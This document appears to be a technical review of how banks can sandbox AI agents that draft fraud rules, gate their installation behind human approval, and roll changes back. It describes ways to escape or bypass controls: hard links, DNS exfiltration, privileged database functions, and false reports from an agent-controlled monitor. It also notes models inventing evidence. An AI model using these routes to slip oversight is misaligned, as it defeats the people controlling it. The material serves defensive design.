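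Hard links cause a subtler problem. A hard link is a second name for the same file. If notes.txt in the shared directory is a hard link to a rule file elsewhere on the machine, writing to notes.txt changes the rule file. Docker's access policy checks the name the agent used, so it does not catch this.

The private clone is probably the best choice for drafting rules. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses the same arrangement, and a person fetches the agent's work by hand at the end of the day. The clone protects the original files from changes, but Docker warns that the agent can still read everything in the mounted repository, including password files that Git ignores. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, reduces this exposure by leaving out recognised credential files when copying a project into the microVM.

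### When the rule store is on another machine

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes a sandbox's "south" boundary, which faces the host, from its "north" boundary, which faces other machines. Namespaces, gVisor and microVMs mainly protect the south boundary, but the bank's rule store is on another machine, across the north boundary.

To write to a remote store, a program needs a network route to it and a credential that the store accepts. Let Rₛ and Kₛ mean that the sandbox has such a route and such a credential, let Rₕ and Kₕ mean the same for the host, and let E mean that the program has escaped to the host. Leaving aside indirect paths such as the build server, the program can write to the store only if

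(Rₛ ∧ Kₛ) ∨ (E ∧ Rₕ ∧ Kₕ)

is true. Better kernel isolation makes E less likely, but has no effect on Rₛ ∧ Kₛ. If the sandbox contains the database password and can connect to the database, the agent can change the limit with an ordinary database command, and the hypervisor will have worked perfectly. PocketOS lost its data through the same combination.

Kernel isolation protects the host, while missing credentials and blocked routes provide most of the protection for a remote rule store. If the host also has no credential for the store, Kₕ is false and even escaping the sandbox does not directly give write access. A container on a machine without that credential may therefore protect the rules better than a microVM on a laptop that has it.

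This argument has limits. E still matters, especially on a server that also installs approved rules, because an attacker who takes over the host may use it to reach other machines and other people's credentials. Some internal databases accept any connection from the company's network. For those, Kₛ is always true and only the blocked route protects the rules.

The argument rests on how the systems are built because there is little direct measurement. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on a shared benchmark.

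### Limiting egress

The simplest way to limit outgoing traffic is to give the sandbox no network access. Most agents need some access, though, if only to reach a language model or download packages. Designers therefore usually send all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards only permitted connections.

Ghosh's microVM has no network card, and its only channel leads to software on the host. When the agent requests a connection to a permitted site, a proxy on the host looks up the site's address and refuses the connection if the address belongs to a private network or to the host. If the address passes, the proxy connects to that exact address, so an attacker can't point the site's name to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one a moment later. The proxy then confirms that the encrypted connection is for the same site.

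Address look-ups need their own limit because a program can hide data in the name it looks up. If a program asks for the address of "limit-is-10000.attacker.example", the attacker's name server receives that name. The microVM therefore cannot make look-ups, and the proxy looks up an unlisted name only after someone has approved the connection.

This design suits the bank well. If the rule database has a private address, the proxy refuses connections to it even when someone has mistakenly put it on the list of permitted sites. The agent doesn't need the internal network to get its files, because the host has already copied them into the sandbox.

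Other systems offer similar controls. Docker passes outgoing TCP traffic, which web connections normally use, through a proxy on the host, and by default it blocks UDP, another common kind of traffic. DeepSeek's platform sets separate rules for each sandbox, so a sandbox can be allowed to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones.

A list of permitted sites cannot separate harmless operations from dangerous ones on the same site. Sandlock can also filter web requests by type and path. If the bank's rule store has a web interface, such a filter could allow requests that read a rule and refuse those that change one. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to filter it this way, so programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate. Otherwise, the proxy can check only the traffic's destination.

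Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a data leak through a permitted address and concludes that allowing an address grants access to every function available there. Ghosh notes a similar limit in Tracekit Box, which controls the sites an agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them.

### Keeping credentials outside

Any command in a sandbox can read a credential stored in a file there, so several designs leave the real credential with the proxy. In Tracekit Box, the agent has only a made-up placeholder for the key. When the agent sends a request to the one site where the key is valid, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. The proxy blocks the placeholder in any other traffic it can read, and removes the real key from any reply. Docker's proxy also adds keys on the host's side.

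An AI tool can use a key without being able to copy it. Docker's default settings let programs in the sandbox send requests to the user's SSH agent, a helper program on the host that holds the user's private keys for logging in to other machines. The keys stay on the host, but any program in the sandbox can have the helper use them to log in or sign data. If the user's key allows changes to the main branch of the bank's rule repository, the AI tool can make those changes too, provided it can reach the repository.

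For that reason, the bank must keep the rule store's write credential out of the proxy as well as the sandbox. The proxy can reasonably hold a read-only credential, or one that can write only to the draft branch.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has taken over its entire virtual machine and may have help from the host. It builds on OpenShell, an Nvidia agent runtime in which a supervisor checks outgoing connections and adds credentials to them. *Airlock* moves this supervisor into a second virtual machine, which the processor isolates from both the agent and the host. An agent that reaches the network without going through the supervisor still has no credentials. In the terms used above, Rₛ is true but Kₛ is still false.

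On a small development board, the arrangement slowed file operations and short network messages by less than 15%, but cut network bandwidth by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues do not guarantee protection against the misuse of authorised remote services. If the policy lets the agent write to the rule store, the second virtual machine will carry out the write.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it confines its Claude models in three products, each with a different kind of user.

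Anthropic runs code from its chat service, Claude.ai, in a gVisor container on its own servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code cannot access the user's computer. A bank could use the same design to analyse exported transfer records, since neither the container nor the analyst's laptop would need a connection to the rule store.

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine and needs access to the user's files and shell. Its sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, lets commands read files, restricts writing to the project directory and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

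Of the three, this design needs the most care at a bank, because a programmer's machine often holds credentials for production. Sandboxed commands may be able to read those credentials, and then only the network block stops the commands from using them. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether to restrict each command, so a careless approval can let one run unrestricted.

Fewer than 40% of the 68 AI coding agent users in Prasakis's survey used a sandbox, though he recruited them informally and warns against generalising from the result.

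Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic did not expect its users to judge shell commands, so it gave them a boundary that does not depend on their approval. Cowork originally ran entirely in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access a folder the user selects and a Claude settings folder, but no other files on the host. Users can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

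The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. The virtual machine receives a session token with narrower permissions, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Two of the design's six main mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if an agent gained full control inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host. The agent loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives its tool calls and has them carried out. While it ran inside the virtual machine, any failure to start the machine made the whole product unusable. Now only the code that Claude executes runs inside, so Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine breaks down.

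Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network connections the code inside it can use. That seems right for the code, but the loop now runs on the host, so security also depends on the loop handling the model's output correctly.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. These programs use a standard called the Model Context Protocol to give an agent extra tools, such as database access. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and some needed other programs on the host. Docker's local MCP servers run on the host too. If the bank installed one that held a password for changing the rule database, the agent could change the rules through it without leaving its virtual machine. An administrator who approves such a server therefore gives the agent write access to the rules, even if the approval looks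 like an ordinary software installation.

### Monitoring from outside

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. When corporate customers examined Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that isolates Claude from the host also blocks the host's monitoring, so EDR software registers all of Cowork's activity as a single virtual machine process.

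Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these logs don't replace live monitoring. For example, a bank might not learn until the next morning that an agent had spent the night searching its files for passwords.

Recording at the boundary recovers part of what is lost. Tracekit Box keeps a signed record of each command that the host starts in the microVM, each connection the agent attempts and each changed file that a user accepts. An attempt to connect to the rule database would appear in this record, although beyond a certain rate Tracekit Box only counts refused connections. The record does not list programs that a command starts inside the microVM, so it might not explain what led to the attempt.

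A monitoring program inside the virtual machine can report more. Edera's system runs one in each virtual machine and shuts the machine down if the program is disabled. But an agent with full control of the machine could presumably leave the program running and send false reports, so the bank would still need the record kept outside it.

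## How does a rule change get from the sandbox into production?

When an AI tool drafts a rule change, the change typically goes through these steps:

1. Staff copy data about past cases into the sandbox.
2. The tool studies the data and drafts a change.
3. A program tests the draft on past cases.
4. The draft runs silently beside the live rule, without affecting any decision.
5. A person reviews the draft and the results.
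6. A separate component, which the tool doesn't control, installs the approved change.
7. If the change turns out badly, staff roll it back, meaning that they restore the previous rule.

Only installation and rollback write to the rule store. If the installation step is weak, a rule that nobody approved can reach production, which is a different failure from a bad rule getting through a weak test or a careless review.

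### Copying the data

A database snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. It never changes, so the tool can repeat a test and get the same result. But it goes out of date. For example, a snapshot taken on Monday doesn't include thefts that happened on Tuesday.

A read replica is a second database server that continuously copies the live one and accepts only queries. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* explains that users of a replica in this widely used open-source database can't even create temporary tables. Changes to the live server reach the replica after a measurable delay, so the same query may give different answers on the two servers.

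Reading from a replica can affect the live server. When an incoming change conflicts with a long query, the replica eventually cancels the query. Administrators can avoid many of these cancellations with a setting that makes the live server keep old versions of rows for longer, but those rows then take up space there. If the live server fails, the replica may take over. PostgreSQL then keeps existing connections open and lets them start transactions that write. The tool's account therefore needs to have no write permission, or a takeover could let the tool change production data.

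Masking removes or replaces details that identify people. EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires banks and other financial firms to anonymise, pseudonymise or randomise any production data they store outside production. It allows exceptions for specific tests, for a limited time and with approval.

The transfer rule needs only an amount and an account age, so the bank can mask names and account numbers by replacing them with codes. Each account should always get the same code. Otherwise the tool could not detect that several thefts of 9,500 went to one account. Randomly shifting each amount by up to 5% would damage the test more, because a transfer of 10,300 might become 9,900 and fall outside the rule.

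| | Snapshot | Read replica | Masked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How current | fixed at one moment | slightly behind the live data | fixed at one moment |
| Same test, same result | yes | not necessarily | yes |
| Connection to the live server | none after copying | continuous | none after copying |
| Personal data | all | all | reduced |

A masked snapshot is usually the best choice for drafting rules, but a replica makes more sense for a tool that has to spot new fraud within minutes.

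Copying a large database in full is slow and expensive, but newer systems avoid most of the copying. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes data branches that start as pointers to existing data and store only what changes afterwards. If an agent deletes a whole table on its branch, everyone else still sees the original. At Bauplan, which runs the system, organisations create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, 95% of them in about 80 ms or less.

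### Why a "read-only" account can still cause changes

The bank might let the tool's account read tables and nothing else. But databases also store functions, small programs that users can call from a query. A function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, as Cockroach Labs explains in its database documentation. If an administrator once wrote such a function to update limits, the tool could change the transfer limit by calling it.

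The tool may be able to call an administrator's function by default, because PostgreSQL lets every account execute new functions unless someone withdraws that right. Conway (2024), in *Re*, a reply on a PostgreSQL mailing list, answered a user who had found that a new account could run an administrator's function without anyone granting it permission.

Making each transaction read-only would block the function's update, but according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction can still cause some writes to disk. If read-only is only the default for an account, the account can override it for its next transaction. On the live server, even a read-only transaction can send a NOTIFY message to other programs. If one of them restarts a payment job whenever it receives a message, the tool can restart payments.

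NOTIFY fails on a PostgreSQL replica, but functions run there can still write to other databases or act outside the database, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. A query on the replica could reach the rule store if the replica has a network route to the store and a credential for it.

Web interfaces have a similar problem. Browsers load pages with GET requests, which the HTTP standard defines as "safe" because the client doesn't ask for any change. However, the passage of the standard quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* still allows a server to do something harmful in response. For example, an old internal page might approve a rule change whenever somebody opens a link, and a proxy that allows only GET requests would let the AI tool open that link.

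The bank avoids all these problems by copying the data into the sandbox as files and giving the tool no connection to the database.

### Testing a draft on past cases

The bank's AI tool once drafted a lower limit of 9,000. Suppose it now drafts a higher limit of 12,000 because most of the transfers the rule holds are honest. The bank applies both versions to last month's transfers. The numbers are invented.

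The live rule held 4,000 transfers, of which 200 were fraud. The draft would have released 900 of them, of which 12 were fraud.

| | Limit of 10,000 | Limit of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers held | 4,000 | 3,100 |
| Fraudulent transfers held | 200 | 188 |
| Honest transfers held | 3,800 | 2,912 |
| Precision | 5.0% | 6.1% |

Precision, the share of held transfers that are fraud, rises from 200/4,000 (5%) to 188/3,100 (about 6.1%). But the rule now misses 12 of the 200 frauds it used to catch, or 6%.

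The bank can't use precision to judge whether the change is worthwhile. Each of the 12 frauds is above 10,000 and at most 12,000, so together they would cost between 120,000 and 144,000 if the bank recovered nothing. In return, 888 honest transfers go through without delay and staff review 900 fewer cases. At a loss of roughly 135 to 162 for each honest transfer no longer delayed, a bank might reasonably accept or reject the change.

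The bank has to test both versions of the rule on the data as it stood when each transfer arrived. If a transfer went to a 12-day-old account 30 days ago, that account is 42 days old today. If the test program uses today's account ages, both versions will release nearly everything. The bank should also test on a month that the tool hasn't analyzed, because a limit that suits one month's thefts may not suit the next month's.

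Even a correct test is limited by what the bank knows about which transfers were fraud. Staff reviewed every held transfer, so the bank knows fairly well which of the 900 were fraud. It knows much less about the unreviewed transfers that the draft limit of 9,000 would hold. The bank learns of fraud among those only if a victim complains, and some complaints arrive months later.

Monthly fraud counts also vary by chance. If frauds occur independently, a month with 12 is consistent with a long-run monthly average anywhere between about 6 and 21.

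The biggest gap is that past thieves were responding to the old limit, so past data can't measure how thieves will react to the new one. Once a few of them discover that 11,900 goes through, thefts just under 12,000 will probably rise, and last month's count of 12 could be a serious underestimate.

### Running the draft silently

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the draft rule processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its decisions. The bank can run the draft in a second rule engine, send that engine a copy of every transfer, and store its decisions in a log that the payment system never reads. The live engine keeps applying the limit of 10,000.

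This catches faults that exported data can hide. The live feed might give account age in hours, or leave it blank for joint accounts, while the export had already been cleaned up. The bank also gets reliable new results for the 12,000 limit at no extra risk, because the live rule still holds transfers between 10,000 and 12,000 for staff to review.

Loading the draft into the live engine with its output switched off would be cheaper, but it would need approval first, because the draft would already be in production, where a slow or faulty rule could delay real payments.

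Customers and thieves experience only the live rule, so a silent run can't show how they would react to the draft. To find out, the bank has to let the draft decide some real cases, perhaps 5% of transfers at first. That can cause real losses, and it needs the same approval as any other production change.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs the exact edit, the test results, and the cases where the two versions produce different decisions. For the limit of 12,000, those cases might include all 12 frauds and a sample of the 888 honest transfers.

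A proposed change needs checkable evidence more than a well-written explanation. *AURA* (2026) describes AI agents that diagnose and adjust recommender systems, with read-only access to data and a sandboxed copy of the code. Engineers trusted the agents' findings because they could check them. The checks were necessary because the language model had invented identifiers and inflated severity scores. A named person is responsible for every change that ships, and rejecting a suggestion is considered normal.

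Some systems let a language model decide whether a rule change goes into production. In *Admitted Is Not Effective* (2026), one agent reviews code, another proposes changes to the coding agents' instructions, and a "notary" agent accepts or rejects each proposed change and records the decision. All the agents run on the same model, so the notary may well miss the same problems as the proposer.

Approval is useful only if the system installs the text that the reviewer approved. A language model may write two different edits when given the same request twice. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), which lets a model propose additions to its agents' prompts, therefore has an option to apply the file that a person reviewed instead of asking the model again.

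### Guarded Commits: checking approval at the moment of installation

Before agents, the person who approved a software change often installed it with their own login. Now an agent may hold the credential while a person reviews the change in a separate program, so the agent can install it without waiting for approval. A log entry such as "Alice approved" is of little help because it omits which version she saw and which policy applied.

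*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which only one component, the commit adapter, holds the credential for the final action. The adapter acts only if it finds a valid approval in an append-only ledger, a record where programs can add entries but can't change existing ones. The design is for actions that are hard to undo, such as merging code or publishing an article. A rule change fits because the bank can restore the old limit but can't easily recover money it released in the meantime.

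At the bank, installing the limit of 12,000 would work like this:

1. A transaction manager opens a transaction. It fixes the version of the approval policy and notes how far the ledger extends at that point.
2. A plan validator checks that every possible route through the planned steps passes a suitable approval before installation.
3. The reviewer sees a stored copy of the evidence and approves, edits or rejects the draft.
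4. The ledger records the decision, the evidence, the reviewer's identity, the policy version and a hash of the draft. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it.
5. The adapter checks the record and, if it is valid, installs the draft.

The adapter checks four conditions, and all of them must hold.

**Coverage.** The steps that ran must form a route in the validated plan and include the type of approval that route requires. If the bank has a quick route for spelling corrections, an approval from that route cannot authorise a new limit. The language model never supplies the record of which steps ran.

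**Pinning** requires the reviewer to have decided under the policy version and ledger state that the transaction manager fixed when the transaction began. If the bank decides at noon that changes to limits need a fraud specialist, an ordinary approval from that morning is not valid for a transaction that opens in the afternoon.

**Identity.** The adapter must install the exact file that the reviewer approved. If H is the hash function,

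H(installed file) = H(approved file)

If the reviewer edits the draft, the ledger stores the hashes of the original draft, the edit and the result, and the adapter installs the result. If a tool changes the draft after approval, the draft's hash no longer matches the approved one, so the adapter rejects it.

The design can reuse an earlier decision only if the policy is the same, the relevant facts match exactly after trivial differences such as line endings are removed, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. The ledger then gets a new record that points to the original decision. An automatic approval must come from a rule that the policy permits, and the case must pass that rule's checks.

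The identity check supplies the guarantee about the approval step that Rushby's noninterference condition left open.

Under the threat model, the agent and the program that coordinates its steps are untrusted. An attacker who controls both can prevent installation but can't forge an approval. The trusted base consists of the transaction manager, the plan validator, the adapter and the service that writes to the ledger, and an attacker who controls any of these defeats the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to get the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest three ways to ensure this, which can be combined: short-lived tokens that work for only one approved action, a proxy that blocks unapproved requests, and a sandbox from which the agent can only ask the adapter to act. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically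 run commands with access to the user's credentials, which would make the check pointless.

Each approval has a single decision-maker. The design would need an extension before a bank could demand two signatures.

If a fault between the ledger and the rule store makes the installation request fail, the adapter retries it with the same identification code, so that a rule store that checks these codes can detect the repeat. Otherwise, the store could carry out an instruction such as "raise the limit by 2,000" twice, raising a limit of 10,000 to 14,000. "Set the limit to 12,000" is safer because repeating it doesn't change the result.

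Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 records of past decisions, or traces, from three public datasets: code changes by AI agents, machine translations of Wikipedia articles, and suggestions from a writing assistant. For each dataset, they simulated how many human reviews the system could have skipped and how often the result would have differed from the human's recorded decision.

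| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped by reusing decisions | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all traces | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped after adding automatic rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all traces | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

The writing assistant had no automatic rule, so its figures didn't change. The rule for code changes approved edits that touched only documentation, and it caused little disagreement. The translation rule approved short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terminology and structure. The human had decided differently on about 63% of the reviews that this rule skipped. The ledger let the researchers trace the extra disagreement to the translation rule. That is useful for an audit, but it would help little if the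 bad translations were already public.

These results are weak evidence for the security of the design. The researchers didn't run it in a live system, compare it with an existing approval process, or attack the adapter. The plan validator made no mistakes on 999 plans, but the researchers wrote those plans and their faults themselves. Recomputed hashes matched in all 252,386 traces with a stored file, which shows that the records can be reconstructed. None of the datasets contains proof of the reviewers' authority, so that part of the test used invented data.

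The case for the design rests on sound reasoning. A bank changes few rules compared with the number of transfers it handles, so it has little to gain from skipping reviews. It could leave out reuse and automation and keep the other three checks.

### Installing several changes together, and undoing them

A rule change may affect more than one table. Suppose the bank raises the limit to 12,000 and adds a list of accounts that it always holds. If the installer fails halfway, the engine might load the higher limit without the list. Sheng and colleagues avoid this by running each job on a temporary branch and publishing all its tables in one step at the end, so other users see either every change or none.

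They also found a gap in their own design by building a formal model of it. A failed job leaves its half-finished branch open for debugging. A second agent can start a new branch from there and later merge it into production, along with the half-finished tables. Forbidding branches from branches would close the gap, but they hesitate to do so because agents can use such branches to resume failed work. In their sample code, one script creates a branch, runs the job and merges the result into production when its checks pass, without human approval. To require approval, a bank would have to deny the agent permission to merge.

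A rollback changes the rule store, so someone has to approve it if only approved changes are to take effect. Waiting for a committee during a wave of thefts would be expensive, so the bank can approve the rollback together with the original change, which lets the staff on duty use it immediately. The regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union also requires financial firms to have rollback and recovery procedures for disruptions to their systems.

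Restoring an old copy of the whole rule store is simple but can erase later work. If the bank raised the limit on Monday and fixed a different rule on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's copy to undo the new limit also removes Tuesday's fix. *ANNEAL* (2026), a system that edits an agent's stored rules after failures, saves the reason for each edit, its origin, and instructions for reversing it. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* makes one commit (a saved set of changes) per cycle and skips any file in which a person has unsaved edits, so that staff can reverse the cycle cleanly.

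Rollback restores the rule but does not recover money that thieves transferred while the limit was 12,000. The bank should also list and review the transfers that went through under that limit.

### RCMbox: an agent that edits a branch

RCMbox is a medical billing system for healthcare providers. It keeps each client's validation rules and workflows in a code repository separate from the billing engine, according to Health Samurai's *RCMbox*. A user might ask the built-in AI agent for a rule that finds claims missing a provider's identification number.

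Health Samurai's *Overview* describes the procedure. The user chooses a branch and types a request, and RCMbox starts Claude Code in that branch's own directory. The agent edits the files and commits the changes. The user looks at the differences, runs the changed workflow and asks for corrections. When satisfied, the user uploads the branch and opens a pull request, a request for others to review the changes and merge them into another branch.

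According to Health Samurai's *Security and Isolation*, the agent can read, create and edit files in its directory and run a limited set of Git commands. It has no network access, no secrets and no access to clinical data through the system's interface. The main branch is read-only in the administration screen. These limits are sensible, and a small billing team could understand them.

The code that the agent writes can do more than the agent itself. Health Samurai's *Git Worktrees* explains that when a user runs a workflow on a branch, the billing worker, which also runs the live workflows, uses that branch's code. A sample request in Health Samurai's *Editing Workflows with the Agent* is for a step that posts claim totals to Slack at an address stored in an environment variable. The code therefore gets network access and at least some stored settings once a user presses "Run", which normally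 happens before the pull request. The bank's tool had a similar path through the build server that ran draft test scripts. Running draft code on a separate worker with test data and no production credentials would close this path.

Branches also share one folder of installed software packages with the main branch. If code on a draft branch can write to that folder, it can change what the main branch runs, and the change won't appear in any pull request.

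Protecting only the main branch would leave clients' rules exposed under Health Samurai's *Branch-per-Client Model*, which recommends a separate live branch for each client. The administration screen enforces the block on main, but Health Samurai's *API Reference* shows that programs can also start the agent directly and name a branch in the request. It would be safer for the server to block the agent from every live branch, however the request arrives.

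### Agent Gym: rules from an expert's correction

*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud, 2026) describes a system for correcting an AI agent's output without changing the agent's code. In its example, the agent processes invoices. When an expert notices a mistake in a single case, the system helps the expert write a rule that corrects the output in similar cases.

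Each rule has conditions and an action. Ordinary code checks the conditions, using 21 operators such as "equals" and "is greater than", so the same output always matches the same rules. Of the three types of action, only the simplest, setting a field to a fixed value, is fully deterministic. The other two call a language model to work out the correction.

The expert describes the problem in plain language and a model proposes conditions. Code then puts the proposal through three checks:

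1. The rule must have the correct format.
2. It must match the case that the expert complained about. If it doesn't, the model broadens the conditions.
3. It should not match other cases in a sample of past ones. If it does, the model adds conditions to exclude them.

The cycle runs up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the expert sees a warning and decides what to do. Ordinary code runs the cycle, so nothing the model writes can bypass it. After approval, a component called the Rule Writer checks for conflicts with existing rules, backs up the whole rule base and saves the new rule with the approver's name. Staff can later switch off one rule without deleting it, or restore the backup. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues recommend a second approval from a manager in some cases, and require several people to approve changes to the agent's permanent logic.

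They write that the cycle "guarantees rule correctness before human approval". That claim is too strong, because the checks compare a rule with one complaint and a sample of other cases, and a rule that passes can still be wrong about cases outside the sample. The third check can also make rules too narrow. Suppose the bank's expert complains that the system held a customer's payment to a builder. A good rule might release payments to any established builder, but the check would treat other builders' payments as unintended matches and could add the builder's name or an exact range of amounts to the rule. The narrower rule would resolve this complaint but help almost no other customers.

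Agent Gym separates drafting from installation less strictly than *Guarded Commits*. The learning agent that proposes a rule also coordinates the Rule Writer, so the protection depends on the framework's code and on who can use the approval function. A bank could keep the three checks and send the approved rule to a separate adapter that holds the only credential. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues provide a working implementation and a test suite for invoices, but do not report how often the checks stop a bad rule.

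## How well do the checks on proposed changes work?

Even with a design such as Guarded Commits, the bank installs a bad rule if its reviewer approves it. How many bad rules reach production depends on what the checks can detect and how many changes people have to review.

### AllPath: a trading agent that revises its own rules

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of checks on proposed changes in use. AllPath is a trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which follows real market prices but holds no real money. Each trading strategy is a file with four parts: a thesis (the reason for holding a stock), rules for buying and selling, an authorization level and a status. During market hours, ordinary code compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without using a language model.

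When a price triggers a rule, the authorization level determines whether the system notifies the operator, queues an order for approval, or places the order itself within fixed caps. The status determines whether the system monitors the strategy.

Every night a language model reviews the day. It can read market data and the strategy files, but it can't place orders or edit the files. It can only propose a revision, which must pass three checks before it takes effect:

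1. The current strategy file must match, byte for byte, the file that the model started from.
2. The revision must have a higher version number.
3. The revision may change only the thesis and the rules.

The first check prevents one change from silently undoing another. Suppose two drafts at the bank both start from a limit of 10,000 and an account age of 30 days. One lowers the limit to 9,000 and the other raises the age to 45 days. If the bank installs the first file and then the second, the limit goes back to 10,000 even though nobody decided to raise it. A review of AllPath's code caught this fault before release. Approving an old proposal would have undone the tightening of a stop-loss, a rule that sells when the price falls below a set level.

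The third check prevents the model from ever changing a strategy's authorization or status. The model can move a stop-loss, but it can't switch off a strategy's monitoring or let the strategy trade without approval. Only the operator can change the order caps, the choice of model and the access keys. If a revision fails a check, the strategy stays as it was.

### With and without human approval

Zhang ran the nightly revisions under two policies, first with human approval and then without it.

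| | August 11 to 27 | August 27 to October 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | operator approves each revision | automatic after code checks |
| Revisions proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoed by the operator | 2 | no veto before installation |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Time from proposal to decision | median 8.8 hours | about 2 minutes |

One of the four approved revisions fixed a serious error. A strategy for Nvidia shares expressed its target as a decimal, 0.2 for 20% of the portfolio, but one of its buying rules had the condition "position weight < 12", intended to mean 12%. As a decimal, 12 means 1,200%, so the condition was always true and the cap had no effect. The model detected the error and proposed caps in decimals.

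The two vetoes came from a disagreement about the market. Chip shares had risen well above the prices at which the strategies would buy. The model proposed buying near the current price, but the operator expected the shares to fall back and preferred to wait. Both proposals had passed every code check. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so the paper doesn't show whether the vetoes were good decisions.

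In the second period, 32 of the 56 revisions were for the paper account and 24 were for an account that mirrors the operator's real holdings but never places orders. The revisions added 19 rules, 11 of which the operator later removed, after a median of eight days. Four of the removals were of the same exit rule for options, which the model had added to four strategies on the same night. Zhang points out that a removed rule was not necessarily wrong, because an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons.

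A rule can therefore be reviewed after it is installed, but it is live in the meantime. If the bank had installed its limit of 12,000 and removed it eight days later, about three of the 12 monthly frauds from its test would have gone through.

The operator also used a chat assistant, whose revisions needed approval throughout. In the second period it made 57 proposals. The operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The operator had probably asked for many of these changes, so the low rejection rate is not evidence of careless review. The three checks in code rejected no proposals, but that does not make them useless, because they guard against rare events, such as a model trying to extend its own permissions, and none may have occurred in seven and a half weeks.

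The worst failures didn't involve a revision. For several days, all four live strategies had the status "draft", which the monitoring code ignores, so their stop-losses were inactive even though every screen displayed the strategies normally. The operator found the problem by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label. In another case, the broker's server returned a success response without an order number, and the system recorded five orders that never existed and marked the rules behind them as used. The operator noticed this while reading the trading journal.

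A bank could have the same problem if its engine never loads an approved rule. The bank could detect this by regularly sending the engine a test transfer that the rule must hold.

AllPath is one system with one operator, who is also the paper's first author. The two periods were consecutive and the market moved during them, and Zhang does not claim that either policy was safer. But the record shows that people caught problems the code could not, though sometimes late.

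### What code can check

Code can check a proposed rule against anything that somebody has written down precisely. The remaining questions need judgment. For a new transfer limit, the division might look like this:

| Code can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|
| Does the file have the correct format? | Is stopping these thefts worth the delays? |
| Is the limit between 5,000 and 20,000? | Was last month a typical month? |
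| Did the draft start from the current version? | How will thieves react to the new limit? |
| Does it change only the transfer rule? | Does the evidence support the stated reason? |

Staff can move some questions from the right column to the left. A check that every portfolio weight lies between 0 and 1 would have caught AllPath's faulty cap, but someone has to think of it first. After each bad rule, it is worth asking whether a simple check would have stopped it.

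A language model can also review drafts, and it doesn't need such precise instructions, but it may miss errors that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. The AI reviewer's detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the bugs, depending on how much unstated knowledge of the field each one required. One function calculated an interest-type rate by the wrong method. In all five runs, the AI reviewer flagged an assumption about sorting instead and marked the function correct. A panel of four models, including ones from OpenAI and Google, produced the same range of detection rates.

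AI-written reviews may not help human experts much either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews led expert developers to find more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and didn't save them any time.

### Do approved changes improve results?

A change can pass review without helping. *Admitted Is Not Effective* tested this on 880 pull requests from two Python projects, following a preregistered plan. After every ten pull requests, the notary agent ruled on proposed edits to the coding agents' instructions. Each proposed edit had to cite code review comments.

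The notary accepted 55 of 89 proposals. It rejected eight for citing comments that didn't exist, 25 for weak evidence and one for a contradiction. These rejections are useful because a person skimming the proposals might well have believed the invented comments.

The researchers then ran 120 issues that the agents had not learned from, each twice with the original instructions and twice with the edited ones. The agents solved the issue in 62 of 240 attempts with the original instructions and 56 of 240 with the edited ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of review comments didn't measurably improve either.

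One cause was a lack of evidence to learn from. The reviewing agent averaged only 0.45 comments per pull request, while the researchers had planned for about six. The notary also judged each proposal by the evidence it cited and never measured its effect. Nobody could tell later which rules had worked, and the system didn't delete any.

Another possible cause is that the edited rules were instructions to a language model, which may ignore them. When the researchers planted a simple instruction to add a comment once per file, the agents followed it in 65% of files. They followed a similar instruction for each function only 16% of the time. This cause is less relevant to a bank, because a rule engine applies every rule it loads.

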